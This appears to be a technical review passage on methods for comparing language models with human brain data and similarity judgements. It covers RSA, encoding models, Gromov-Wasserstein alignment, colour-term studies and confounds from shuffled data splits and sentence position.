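Ceilings aren't interchangeable either. For RSA, Doerig and colleagues compared each person's RDM with the average RDM of the other seven. For the encoding model, they compared each person's responses with the others' average responses, and the model exceeded this ceiling in some voxels. That can happen because they fitted the model to the same person's data, so it could learn quirks that the other seven people don't share. A score expressed as a share of the ceiling therefore means something different for each method, even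 within one study. Ceilings also can't correct for the choice of items. Ninety-six passages about different objects are easy to tell apart by topic, while Fodor and colleagues chose their sentences so that topic couldn't distinguish them.

A better solution is to analyse many data sets in the same way. Fodor and Suzuki did this with both RSA and voxelwise encoding models, and found positive correlations between language models and the brain in every data set. Transformers usually did only modestly better than simple word vectors, and larger or more complex models had no consistent advantage. Fodor and Suzuki suggest that differences between models in earlier studies may have come from choices of method. This casts some doubt on Li and colleagues' finding, from two data sets, that larger models are more like the brain.

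These studies also used fairly old language models. The newest model named in any of them is Llama 3, and most of the others date from 2015 to 2022. Höfling and colleagues applied both RSA and ridge regression to recent models in 2026, but those were vision models. Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of closed models, so they have to use models with published weights or, like Balabin and colleagues, whatever vectors a company provides.

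## Language models and human judgements

A brain scan produces a pattern of activity for each item, and a researcher can fit a mapping from a model's representations to those patterns. Ratings of pairs and odd-one-out choices show only how items relate to each other, for example that a violin sounds more like a cello than like a trumpet. They don't give coordinates for any item. Judgements are therefore the clearest case for relational methods, since fitting a learned mapping to them requires further assumptions.

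### From judgements to an RDM

Ratings are the easiest human judgements to turn into an RDM. Average ratings of difference already form one, and a researcher can convert average ratings of similarity by subtracting each from the highest value on the scale.

Some older studies of hearing and taste recorded mistakes instead. People heard or tasted one item at a time and named it, and the researchers counted how often they took one item for another. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, converted such counts into similarities with the formula

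s = √(p_xy p_yx / (p_xx p_yy)),

where p_xy is the proportion of times people called item x item y. Suppose they name one flavour correctly 80% of the time and take it for a second flavour 10% of the time. They name the second flavour correctly 60% of the time and take it for the first 30% of the time. The similarity is √(0.10 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.60)), or 0.25.

An RDM holds only one number per pair, so the formula merges two kinds of mistake that people made at different rates. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that similarity judgements violate the rules that distances obey, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. One such rule is symmetry, and another is that the direct route between two points can't be longer than a detour through a third. The moon is a little like a lamp, because it shines, and a little like a ball, because it is round, but a lamp isn't much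 like a ball. If people rate the moon as 1 away from each, and the lamp and the ball as 6 apart, no map can reproduce their ratings, because on a map the lamp and the ball could be at most 2 apart. RSA can use these ratings unchanged, but converting them to coordinates would distort them.

Odd-one-out choices are harder to turn into an RDM. The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, but the objects form 1.7 million pairs, so each pair came up only about eight times on average. Counting how often people separated two objects would therefore give very rough distances. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) instead gave each object 70 non-negative numbers and adjusted them to predict people's choices. They used the dot product of two objects' numbers as the similarity and built the human RDM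 from these values.

A researcher could also train a mapping to predict the 70 numbers, if they accept the assumptions that 70 dimensions are enough, that no value is negative, and that similarity is a sum of products. Multidimensional scaling makes different assumptions, and its map can be rotated freely, so no single coordinate has meaning on its own.

Researchers can also get coordinates directly by asking people to rate each word on named dimensions, such as how strongly they experience what it refers to through taste or touch. This method works well only if the dimensions are well chosen. Avitan and Golan avoided human coordinates by fitting weights to the model's activations, but they had to assume a formula for turning similarities into choices.

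### Colour words and perceived colour

Colour is a popular test case because colour scientists have worked out coordinates for it. In the CIELAB colour space, one axis runs from dark to light, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow, and the distance between two colours is meant to match how different they look. Researchers can therefore compare this space with a language model's representations using either RSA or a learned mapping. Abdou and colleagues did both in 2021 with BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

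The human data came from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. For RSA, the researchers kept the 18 most common terms and placed each one at the average position of the samples given that name. They used Kendall's correlation to compare the 153 similarities between these positions with the similarities between the model's vectors for the same words. Kendall's correlation takes two pairs of colours at a time and checks whether both sets of similarities rank them in the same order. The score is the share of cases that agree minus the share that disagree, so a correlation of 0.24 means that, if there are no ties, 62% agree and 38% disagree.

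The linear mapping predicted the CIELAB position of each sample from the word vectors. Its score is selectivity, here the variance explained with the real colours minus the variance explained after shuffling them. The table gives the best layer's score for each language model.

| Source of the word vectors | RSA (Kendall) | Linear mapping (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, single words | 0.16 | 0.75 |
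| BERT, words in template sentences | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, single words | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, words in template sentences | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| FastText, one fixed vector per word | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

RoBERTa's best layer reached an RSA correlation of 0.33 with single words, although in that condition the average over layers was close to zero.

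The linear mapping's score is not directly comparable with the RSA score, even though it is three or four times as large. The RSA score is the balance of agreements over disagreements in rank, and the mapping's score is a difference between two proportions of variance. They also describe different items, 18 terms in one case and 330 samples in the other. Even with the same items, the scores could differ widely, because the mapping can give more weight to the units that carry colour, while RSA counts every unit equally. In the study, 30 to 40 dimensions were enough to explain about 70% of the variance in the CIELAB positions.

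The mapping score is also less impressive than it looks. Each sample's vector was an average of the vectors for the terms people used for it, weighted by how often they used each one. Samples that people named similarly therefore had almost the same vector. Once the mapping has learned roughly where the blues are, it can place a new blue sample fairly well, even if the vector for "blue" is an arbitrary list of numbers.

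The shuffled control doesn't rule this out. It reassigned colours sample by sample, so samples with the same name no longer had similar colours and the mapping had nothing to learn. A stricter control would give each term an arbitrary vector and leave the colours alone. Since even co-occurrence counts scored at least 0.70, arbitrary vectors might score well too. If so, the useful evidence about language models would be their small lead over the simpler vectors.

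The RSA correlations avoid this problem because each term counts once. They show a modest match that seems to come mostly from broad groupings. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of violet include purple, lavender, pink and orange, but the order within such groups doesn't match consistently. On this measure, co-occurrence counts mostly did worse than the language models, while FastText did about as well as BERT and ELECTRA.

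Abdou and colleagues also used the separate RSA score for each colour term to ask why some match perceived colour better than others. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, and those that modify a wide range of nouns matched better. RSA gives a score for each term more directly than a mapping fitted to all the samples at once, but 18 terms are few for this kind of analysis.

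Newer models show a similar contrast between the methods. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested six models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on thousands of colour descriptions in several languages. They compared the models with CIELAB using a nonlinear version of CKA. On samples of 122 English descriptions, five models' scores peaked between 0.20 and 0.26, usually in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. A linear probe on Mistral-7B, however, separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

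The probe's accuracy and the CKA score aren't on the same scale. Guessing on the warm–cool task would be right about half the time, and a probe can get most answers right by recognising a word like "green" in the description. A high CKA score requires the whole arrangement of colours to match, including shades that the description barely specifies. In the four models tested on the full English set, peak CKA scores were 0.31 to 0.40 for descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", and below 0.10 for those without one, such as "shark skin".

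Loyola and colleagues argue that probes are most accurate in the layers that match CIELAB best. Their evidence is weak. Of 120 correlations between measures of geometry and probe accuracy, only 12.5% were significant, and chance would produce about 5%. The Mistral probe was most accurate at layer 6, while the model's match with CIELAB peaked at the first layer in the matched samples.

### Asking the model for ratings

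Researchers can also ask a language model the same questions they ask people. For example, they can prompt it to rate how similar two colours are, repeat this for every pair, and collect the ratings in a table. This works even with closed models, whose internal activations researchers can't access. Since the human and model data are both pairwise ratings without coordinates, the obvious way to compare them is to compare the two tables. This compares only answers, so it can't show how the model represents colour internally.

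Marjieh and colleagues collected similarity ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for six kinds of sensory judgement. The prompt described each item in text, for instance as the hexadecimal code that web designers use for a colour, and gave three human ratings as examples. The researchers took ten ratings per pair from each model, averaged them, and correlated the averages with the human data.

| Judgement | Items | Correlation with people | Model |
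|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The highest scores are for qualities that are easy to write as numbers, so simple arithmetic might account for some of them. But subtracting one pitch from another would not explain why the models' ratings jumped at exactly 12 semitones, or one octave, an interval at which Western listeners also hear tones as especially similar.

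Four of the six human data sets were already published and could have been in the training data. The other two, on pitch and consonants, were new. For these, the researchers also measured how well one half of the participants agreed with the other half, and found correlations of 0.90 and 0.46. They conclude that GPT-4 performs about as well as people do. This comparison may slightly overstate GPT-4's performance, because the average of half the participants is noisier than the average of all of them.

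GPT-4's developers had trained it on images as well as text. Its gains on pitch, taste and consonants were about as large as its gain on colour, where images should have helped most. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer text.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared how GPT models and people rated words on named sensory dimensions, rather than how they judged similarity between words. The ratings were close, with an average cosine distance below 0.1 for every model except GPT-3.5, and larger models came closer to people than smaller ones. All the models were still significantly further from people than people were from one another. Because each word has a rating for each sense, researchers can see which senses a model gets wrong, which a single correlation between two similarity tables wouldn't show.

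### What text, behaviour and brain data contain

A correlation between two tables also does not show which properties of the words account for the agreement. Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* by using RSA and probes one after the other.

The researchers collected 26 sets of word vectors. Ten came from text, through older methods such as FastText, and six came from brain recordings and eye tracking. The other ten came from behaviour, including similarity judgements, odd-one-out choices and free associations, where people say the first words that come to mind. Because the vectors' dimensions ranged from voxels to rating scales, the researchers used RSA to compare each pair of sets on the words they shared. The table gives the average Spearman correlations.

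| | Text | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Behaviour | | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Brain | | | 0.12 |

Sets from the same kind of data tended to be most alike, even when different algorithms produced them. Across the text sets, 97% of the three nearest neighbours also came from text, compared with 93% for behaviour.

The brain data match text at only 0.09, but that is almost as well as they match other brain data, at 0.12. Without a correction for noise, we can't tell how much of the gap between text and brain comes from a difference in content.

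Hussain and colleagues examined what each set contains by training linear probes to predict 292 word norms, which are published measurements of properties such as how common, concrete or pleasant a word is. They called the resulting profile of scores a representational content analysis. The median variance explained was 0.38 for text, 0.22 for behaviour and slightly below zero for the brain data. The researchers warn against concluding that brain recordings contain no such information. The recordings covered few words and came from people reading or hearing whole sentences, so the vector for each word was only a rough estimate.

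The best text vectors predicted a word's part of speech and the age at which people learn it better than the best behavioural vectors did. The behavioural vectors were better at predicting how much control people feel over what a word refers to, and how emotionally arousing or pleasant it is. But the sets of vectors covered different words, which gave some probes more training data than others.

The researchers therefore used a shared vocabulary to compare two combinations: the best behavioural vectors joined to text vectors, and two sets of text vectors joined together. Explained variance was higher with the behavioural vectors by 0.08 for control, 0.07 for arousal and 0.05 for pleasantness. Behavioural vectors also helped with norms about goals, movement and morality. Adding more text vectors worked better for norms related to word frequency.

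RSA alone would have shown only that text and behaviour arrange words differently. With the probes, the researchers could add that these text vectors carry less emotional and social content. Most of the norms are human ratings or responses, which may give behavioural vectors some advantage. The result may not hold for current language models, whose vectors contain far more information than FastText's.

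### Matching items from their distances alone

All the comparisons so far require knowing which item in one table corresponds to which item in the other. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment instead estimates this pairing from the distances. If two systems arrange colours in the same way, we should be able to find red in one by looking for the item whose distances to everything else are like those of red in the other.

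Let D hold the distances among n items in one system and D′ the distances in the other. The method looks for a table Γ, whose entry Γᵢₖ says how strongly item i in the first system corresponds to item k in the second. It chooses the Γ that minimises

Σ over i, j, k, l of (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where no entry is negative and every row and column of Γ adds up to 1/n. If i corresponds to k and j corresponds to l, the distance between i and j should be close to the distance between k and l, and the formula penalises any difference. RSA in effect fixes Γ in advance, by pairing every item with itself, and then measures how well the distances agree.

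The earlier example with dog, cat, car and truck shows how much the two methods can disagree. If we divide each table by its largest value, the squared differences under the correct pairing add up to 0.048, but another of the 24 possible pairings has a lower total, 0.031. That pairing matches the model's dog with people's truck, cat with car, car with dog, and truck with cat. Every match is wrong, even though Spearman's correlation under the correct pairing is 0.83. The words form two close pairs that are far from each other, and the distances look much the same whichever pair is the animals, so they don't contain enough detail to identify the words.

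Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied the method to 93 colours. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with pairs of hexadecimal colour codes, this time without example ratings.

There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair up 93 colours, too many to try, so the researchers used a standard algorithm that subtracts εH(Γ) from the sum above, where H is the entropy of Γ. This rewards spreading the weight over several candidates and makes the search smoother. The search can still get stuck at a poor solution, so they ran it 500 times with different values of ε and different starting points, and kept the solution with the lowest sum, leaving out the entropy term. They used the colour labels only after this,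 to calculate the matching rate, which is the share of colours whose largest weight in Γ falls on the same colour. Guessing would give about 1%.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distances (red, green and blue values) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

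GPT-4 is only slightly ahead of CIELAB by correlation, but it matches 85 of the 93 colours correctly, while CIELAB matches 4. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's ratings share a detailed structure with people's that a correlation can't reveal, and that GPT-4 isn't just calculating distances in a standard colour space.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Hues form a rough circle, and rotating or reflecting a circle doesn't change the distances between its points. A small distortion could therefore make a rotated match slightly better than the correct one, and nearly every colour would then be mismatched. Takahashi and colleagues describe the matching rate as highly discontinuous for this kind of search. The rate is useful for testing whether the distances are enough to identify the items, but it is a poor measure of how much two systems differ.

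Studies that use CIELAB as a stand-in for human perception may underestimate how well a language model matches people, because CIELAB itself correlates with people's ratings at only 0.71. GPT-4's high matching rate doesn't contradict the weak match that Loyola and colleagues found inside other models, because it was measured from GPT-4's answers rather than its internal representations. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's vectors, and they say its internal representation of colour might still be unlike ours.

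Takahashi and colleagues found a similar contrast with 27 image networks and the THINGS judgements. Most of the trained networks had RSA correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 with people, whatever their training, but their matching rates differed much more clearly. Some versions of CLIP, which learns from captions, paired about 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly, compared with 0.05% by guessing. Some networks trained on category labels reached about 10%. Networks trained on images alone stayed at chance, although several still grouped objects into broadly human categories. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that used both RSA and Gromov-Wasserstein alignment to compare sixteen networks with human colour judgements. CLIP again matched the human judgements most closely.

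In the object study, many of the networks trained with labels or captions were also at chance when the researchers kept the solution with the lowest sum. Their matching rate rose to about 10% only when the researchers chose, from all 500 solutions, the one with the most correct matches. That selection uses the labels that the method is supposed to do without, although networks trained on images alone barely improved with the same selection. A low matching rate can therefore mean either that two structures differ in detail or that the search failed to find the right match.

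When people and a model have judged the same items, researchers already know which items correspond. They can then look for fine detail more simply than with Gromov-Wasserstein alignment by restricting RSA to pairs within a category, as Fodor and colleagues did with sentences that shared most of their words. The score then can't come from the difference between animals and vehicles, and it doesn't depend on a search for the right pairing. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment is harder to replace when the pairing is in doubt, as when researchers ask whether one person's experience of red corresponds to another's.

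## How stimulus properties and data splits distort the scores

If we keep only the four animal-vehicle pairs in the four-word example, the gap between the two categories can no longer raise the score. Spearman's correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.60, which five of the 24 possible orderings of four pairs would match or exceed.

Learned mappings can also score well for reasons that have little to do with language. Two sentences may produce similar brain activity because they are equally long or because people read them one after the other, and a mapping can use either to predict that activity.

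### Removing one property from an RSA score

Dropping pairs works for a property with a few distinct values, such as category. For a property that varies continuously, such as how common a word is, researchers can use a partial correlation. They build a third RDM from differences in that property and calculate

(r_mh − r_mc r_hc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_hc²)),

where r is the correlation between two RDMs, and m, h and c stand for the model, the human data and the control property. In the four-word example, the control RDM has a 0 for pairs within a category and a 1 for pairs across categories. It correlates at 0.83 with both the model's and people's distances, so the partial correlation is (0.83 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or 0.45. This is lower than 0.60 because it still includes dog–cat and car–truck, which the model and people rank in opposite orders.

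Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, asked how much of the match between people and language models comes from concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. "Table" is concrete and "justice" is abstract. They used 40 German nouns from a single cluster of related words. Eight were clearly concrete and eight clearly abstract, and the two groups were similar in frequency, length and spelling.

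Forty nouns make 9,880 possible sets of three. Each of 40 participants saw 247 of these sets and picked the word least like the other two, so each set received one judgement. Any two words appear together in 38 sets, and their similarity was the share of those sets in which the participant picked the third word. The participants then rated how concrete each word was.

The models were fastText and word2vec, which are similar, and German versions of BERT and GPT-2. The researchers used only the vectors that enter the first layer of BERT and GPT-2, so the results provide little evidence about how these models represent words in context.

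| Model | Correlation with people's judgements | Correlation with concreteness | Correlation with people, controlling for concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The last column applies the formula above to the published correlations. The results are approximate because the published correlation between people's judgements and concreteness (0.53) already controls for frequency, length and spelling.

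For their main control, Iaia and colleagues instead subtracted what concreteness predicts from the word vectors. They fitted a ridge regression on more than 700 words to predict a word's vector from its concreteness, subtracted the predicted vectors for the 40 nouns, and repeated the RSA. The correlation with people fell by 20.6% on average. The largest drop was 26%, for word2vec, from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing frequency, length or spelling lowered the correlations by less than 7.6%.

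For word2vec, subtracting concreteness from the vectors had a larger effect than the partial correlation did, possibly because subtraction also removes anything else in the vectors that correlates with concreteness. Across these 40 words, concreteness correlates at 0.93 with how easily people can picture what a word refers to, so the study can hardly separate the two. Neither control is complete. The partial correlation assumes that dissimilarity rises with the difference in concreteness, so it would not account for a geometry in which concrete words cluster together and abstract words are far from everything, including one another.

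Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness and not on other dimensions. The convergence on concreteness is well supported, but ruling out other dimensions is too strong, because about four fifths of the correlation remained after they removed concreteness, and that remainder must come from something they didn't test. They also chose words that varied in concreteness but shared a general topic, which would tend to make concreteness more important than in an ordinary sample of words.

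Concreteness is part of what a word means, so a model that matches people on it has captured some of that meaning. The 0.53 would be misleading only if a researcher used it as evidence that word2vec arranges meanings in general as people do.

### Different features that produce the same geometry

A researcher can only control for a property they have thought of. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show what can happen otherwise, starting with two simple systems that tell animate from inanimate objects. Each object has two input features, so it is a point on a plane. In the first system, the similarity of objects x and y is

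exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which depends only on how far apart the points are (σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance). In the second system it is

x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two points as seen from the origin. The second system can't distinguish (1, 1) from (4, 4), because they lie in the same direction, while the first keeps them apart. Both systems separate (1, 4) from (4, 1).

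With birds and bicycles, objects that were far apart also lay in different directions, and the two systems' similarity tables correlated highly. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. With dogs and aeroplanes, distance and direction no longer matched and the correlation was low, a change they call a modulation effect. Neither system had changed, so a researcher who tested only birds and bicycles would have wrongly concluded that the two worked alike.

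Dujmović and colleagues extended the demonstration to recordings from primate and human cortex. They also argue that such confounds are likely in practice because common image sets have nested categories. For example, animals divide into mammals and birds, and mammals into dogs and horses. Members of a group tend to share shape, texture and background, so a system that uses texture could produce much the same RDM as one that uses shape.

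Cross-validation doesn't solve this, since the held-out images have the same nested structure. A better remedy is to choose items that separate the competing features. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* describes an experiment with images that separated whether something was alive from what it looked like. Image-recognition networks grouped the images more by whether they showed living things, while human ventral temporal cortex grouped them more by appearance. Ordinary photographs would have hidden this difference, because being an animal and looking like one usually go together. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, likewise recommend manipulating images according to the theories under test.

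This is harder with language. Researchers can swap the roles of words in a sentence, as Fodor and colleagues did, but they can't make "justice" concrete while keeping the rest of its meaning.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes comparing two systems only along the dimensions that matter for a task. In a simulation, RSA scores soon levelled off because task-irrelevant activity shared by both systems outweighed the relevant activity. Decision variable correlation could exclude the irrelevant activity. The two measures were positively correlated in monkey recordings, so the problem doesn't make RSA useless on real data. Decision variable correlation requires the researcher to choose a task, much as probing requires choosing a property.

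### Test sentences from the same passage as training sentences

The most cited comparison of language models with brain recordings is a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who used encoding models to score 43 language models on three data sets. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best, and in one data set it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better. Even untrained models, with random weights, scored surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took the results as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer architecture itself may make models more brain-like.

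A group in Los Angeles has since re-analysed the same recordings twice. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on fMRI from people reading 168 short passages, one sentence at a time. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) gave equal attention to the other two data sets. In one, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 sentences word by word. In the other, five people listened to eight stories during fMRI.

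Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign each sentence to the training or test set at random. The second sentence of a passage could therefore be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever they mean. A contiguous split holds out whole passages, so sentences from the same passage are never divided between the two sets.

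To measure the effect, the researchers built a baseline with no information about language, which represents sentences in the same passage as similar and sentences in different passages as unrelated. With two passages of two sentences each, the features might be (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0, 0) for the first passage, and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5, 1) for the second. If only the second sentence of the first passage is in the test set, the regression learns weights for the first two columns from the first sentence and predicts a similar response for the second. If the whole first passage is in the test set, those columns are all zeros in the training data, so the regression can't learn anything from them. The baseline therefore scores zero by design with contiguous splits.

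With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL didn't significantly outperform this baseline in any of the three data sets. To find out whether the two explained the same variance, the researchers used variance partitioning. They fitted one regression with the baseline's features, one with GPT2-XL's and one with both, and calculated the share of GPT2-XL's score that the baseline could account for:

1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_GPT2-XL,

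where R² is the variance explained in held-out data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variance, the baseline 3% and both together 4.4%. GPT2-XL adds 1.4 points, or 35% of its own score, so the baseline accounts for the other 65%. (A single ridge penalty tends to shrink a small set of features too much beside GPT2-XL's 1,600, so the researchers gave each set its own penalty.)

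The baseline accounted for more than 80% of GPT2-XL's score for the passages, more than 50% for the electrodes and nearly 100% for the stories. Some of this shared variance may reflect meaning rather than an artefact, because sentences in the same passage are also about the same thing, but it is impossible to tell how much with shuffled splits.

Shuffling raised every score and also changed which layers scored best. For the passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL did best with shuffled splits and the middle layers with contiguous ones. The two sets of layer scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers turned each sentence into a vector. Researchers who used shuffled splits to choose the best layer would probably have chosen a poor one.

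Hadidi and colleagues also repeated the model comparison using contiguous splits. Models that use context still beat fixed word vectors in all three data sets. But among models that use context, how well a model predicted the next word no longer correlated significantly with how well it matched the brain when the researchers used the best way of extracting each model's activations.

GPT-style models, which read only the preceding words, also lost their clear lead over BERT-style models, which read in both directions. Much of that lead had come from representing each sentence by its last token, usually a full stop. Even under contiguous splits, 51.1% of the comparisons for the passages significantly favoured a GPT-style model when the last token was used, but fewer than 10% did when the tokens were averaged or summed.

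Contiguous splits have limits too. In the passage experiments, sentences within a passage began 8 seconds apart, and the last sentence of one passage began 12 seconds before the first sentence of the next. The fMRI signals from neighbouring passages may therefore still overlap, so holding out whole scanner runs would be safer. Contiguous splits can also leave whole topics out of the training data. Hadidi and colleagues avoided this by keeping some passages on each topic for training, but a model can then score well on a test passage from its topic alone.

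### Sentence length, position and word rate

Holding out passages doesn't control for properties that recur in every passage, such as sentence position. Brain responses may change systematically from the first sentence of a passage to the last, so Feghhi and colleagues started with the length and position of each sentence, then added more complex features. The table gives the results for the two passage experiments, using contiguous splits.

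| Features | Variance explained, experiment 1 | Variance explained, experiment 2 | Share of GPT2-XL's score accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% | 39.1% and 60.7% |
| Adding fixed word vectors | 2.48% | 3.95% | 81.2% and 90.1% |
| Adding vectors for word senses | 2.60% | 3.98% | 86.2% and 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% | 89.9% and 97.8% |
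| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% | |

The researchers calculated the shares voxel by voxel, so they don't follow directly from the averages in the other columns. In the second experiment, position, length and fixed word vectors together explained more variance than GPT2-XL did.

Not all of this is a confound, because fixed word vectors, which account for much of the match in the first experiment, carry meaning. The result weakens claims about context and sentence structure more than it weakens the claim that language models and brains both represent the meanings of words. But these passages are poorly suited to testing even that claim. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate (here the number of words per sentence) accounted for about 55% of what fixed word vectors explained, and for more than 80% of what a model of sentence structure explained.

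Variance partitioning can't show which of two correlated features the brain responds to. If important information tends to come at the end of a passage, a position feature will account for variance that comes from the information. In the electrode data, activity in many places rises over the course of a sentence, and earlier work linked this rise to building the sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the variance explained by position could reflect position itself, language that changes with position, or both. They also warn that the share becomes unstable when the language model explains almost no variance, as with the stories.

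Untrained models are a common baseline for measuring what training contributes. In the passages, position and length accounted for 98.4% of untrained GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and 100% in the other. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position in the text, and even random position vectors give sentences in the same position similar representations. Its first layer also tends to make activations positive, so their sum grows with the number of words. An untrained model's score is therefore weak evidence that its architecture is brain-like.

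Subtracting an untrained model's score mostly removes the effects of length and position. It leaves the effects of anything simple that a model learns in training, such as which words are common. The result also depends on the architecture, since an untrained model without position vectors would give a different baseline. Adding named features to the regression makes it clearer what the researcher has ruled out.

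### How far the criticism reaches

In *Open reviews*, Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works on encoding models, replied to a 2025 preprint of the second re-analysis. He agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results of the 2021 study. But he worried that readers would dismiss encoding models altogether, even though most of the studies he checked had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. The published version of the re-analysis includes a count of 28 studies that used other recordings, only one of which had shuffled its data.

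Nastase also pointed out that other studies had found the relationship between next-word prediction and brain scores in larger data sets. Caucheteux and King found it in fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, and Antonello and Huth found it in people who each listened to five hours of stories. The three disputed data sets are small, and two of them consist of short, artificial texts. The analysis was also limited to brain areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Responses in these areas may be strong for every sentence and so vary less with meaning.

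Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three data sets and describe other evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. They add that fitting 1,600 features to a few hundred sentences may put GPT2-XL at a disadvantage against simpler models.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity across a wide network in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither how surprising the words were nor how much each layer compressed its information reproduced the pattern of scores across layers. The match therefore seems real, but it does not seem to be good evidence that models and brains predict or compress language in the same way. It may come mainly from the meanings of words.

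Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and fMRI persisted after dimensionality reduction and occurred only for models trained on human language. Sentence length alone can't easily explain the second result. But the correlations also depended on the models having positional information, so word order may matter to the match, or position may be a confound here too.

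### Problems that affect both methods

A confound such as sentence length can raise both an RSA score and an encoding score. Suppose three sentences have 5, 10 and 15 words. One unit in a language model tracks only sentence length, with values of 5, 10 and 15, and so does a voxel, with responses of 10, 20 and 30. An encoding model predicts the voxel perfectly from the unit. The distances between sentences are 5, 5 and 10 in the language model and 10, 10 and 20 in the brain, so RSA also gives a perfect correlation.

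Researchers can control for length in either method, by adding it to the regression or by using an RDM of length differences in a partial correlation. Controlling for it in only one method would leave the other score inflated. The choice between the last token and an average over tokens also affects both methods, because it changes the model vectors that both analyses use.

Slow changes in brain activity are easier to overlook in RSA, because fixed RSA has no training and test sets to separate. Neighbouring sentences still have similar scans, and a language model that receives the preceding sentences as context may also give them similar vectors. In the larger passage experiment, 384 sentences make 73,536 pairs, of which 576 are within a passage. If those pairs were two standard deviations closer than the rest in both the brain and model tables, and the tables were otherwise unrelated, the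 correlation between the tables would be about 0.03. That is small, but some RSA scores in studies of language and the brain are below 0.05.

Leaving out pairs from the same passage, or from the same scanner run, removes this source of agreement with little loss. It doesn't remove the effect of position, because the first sentences of different passages may still resemble one another. Removing that effect also requires a control RDM for position.

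RSA and encoding models can also miss the same difference. In the simulation by Toneva and colleagues, both methods' scores stayed about the same as two brain areas responded less and less alike. This was true of RSA even when the researchers compared the two areas' RDMs directly.
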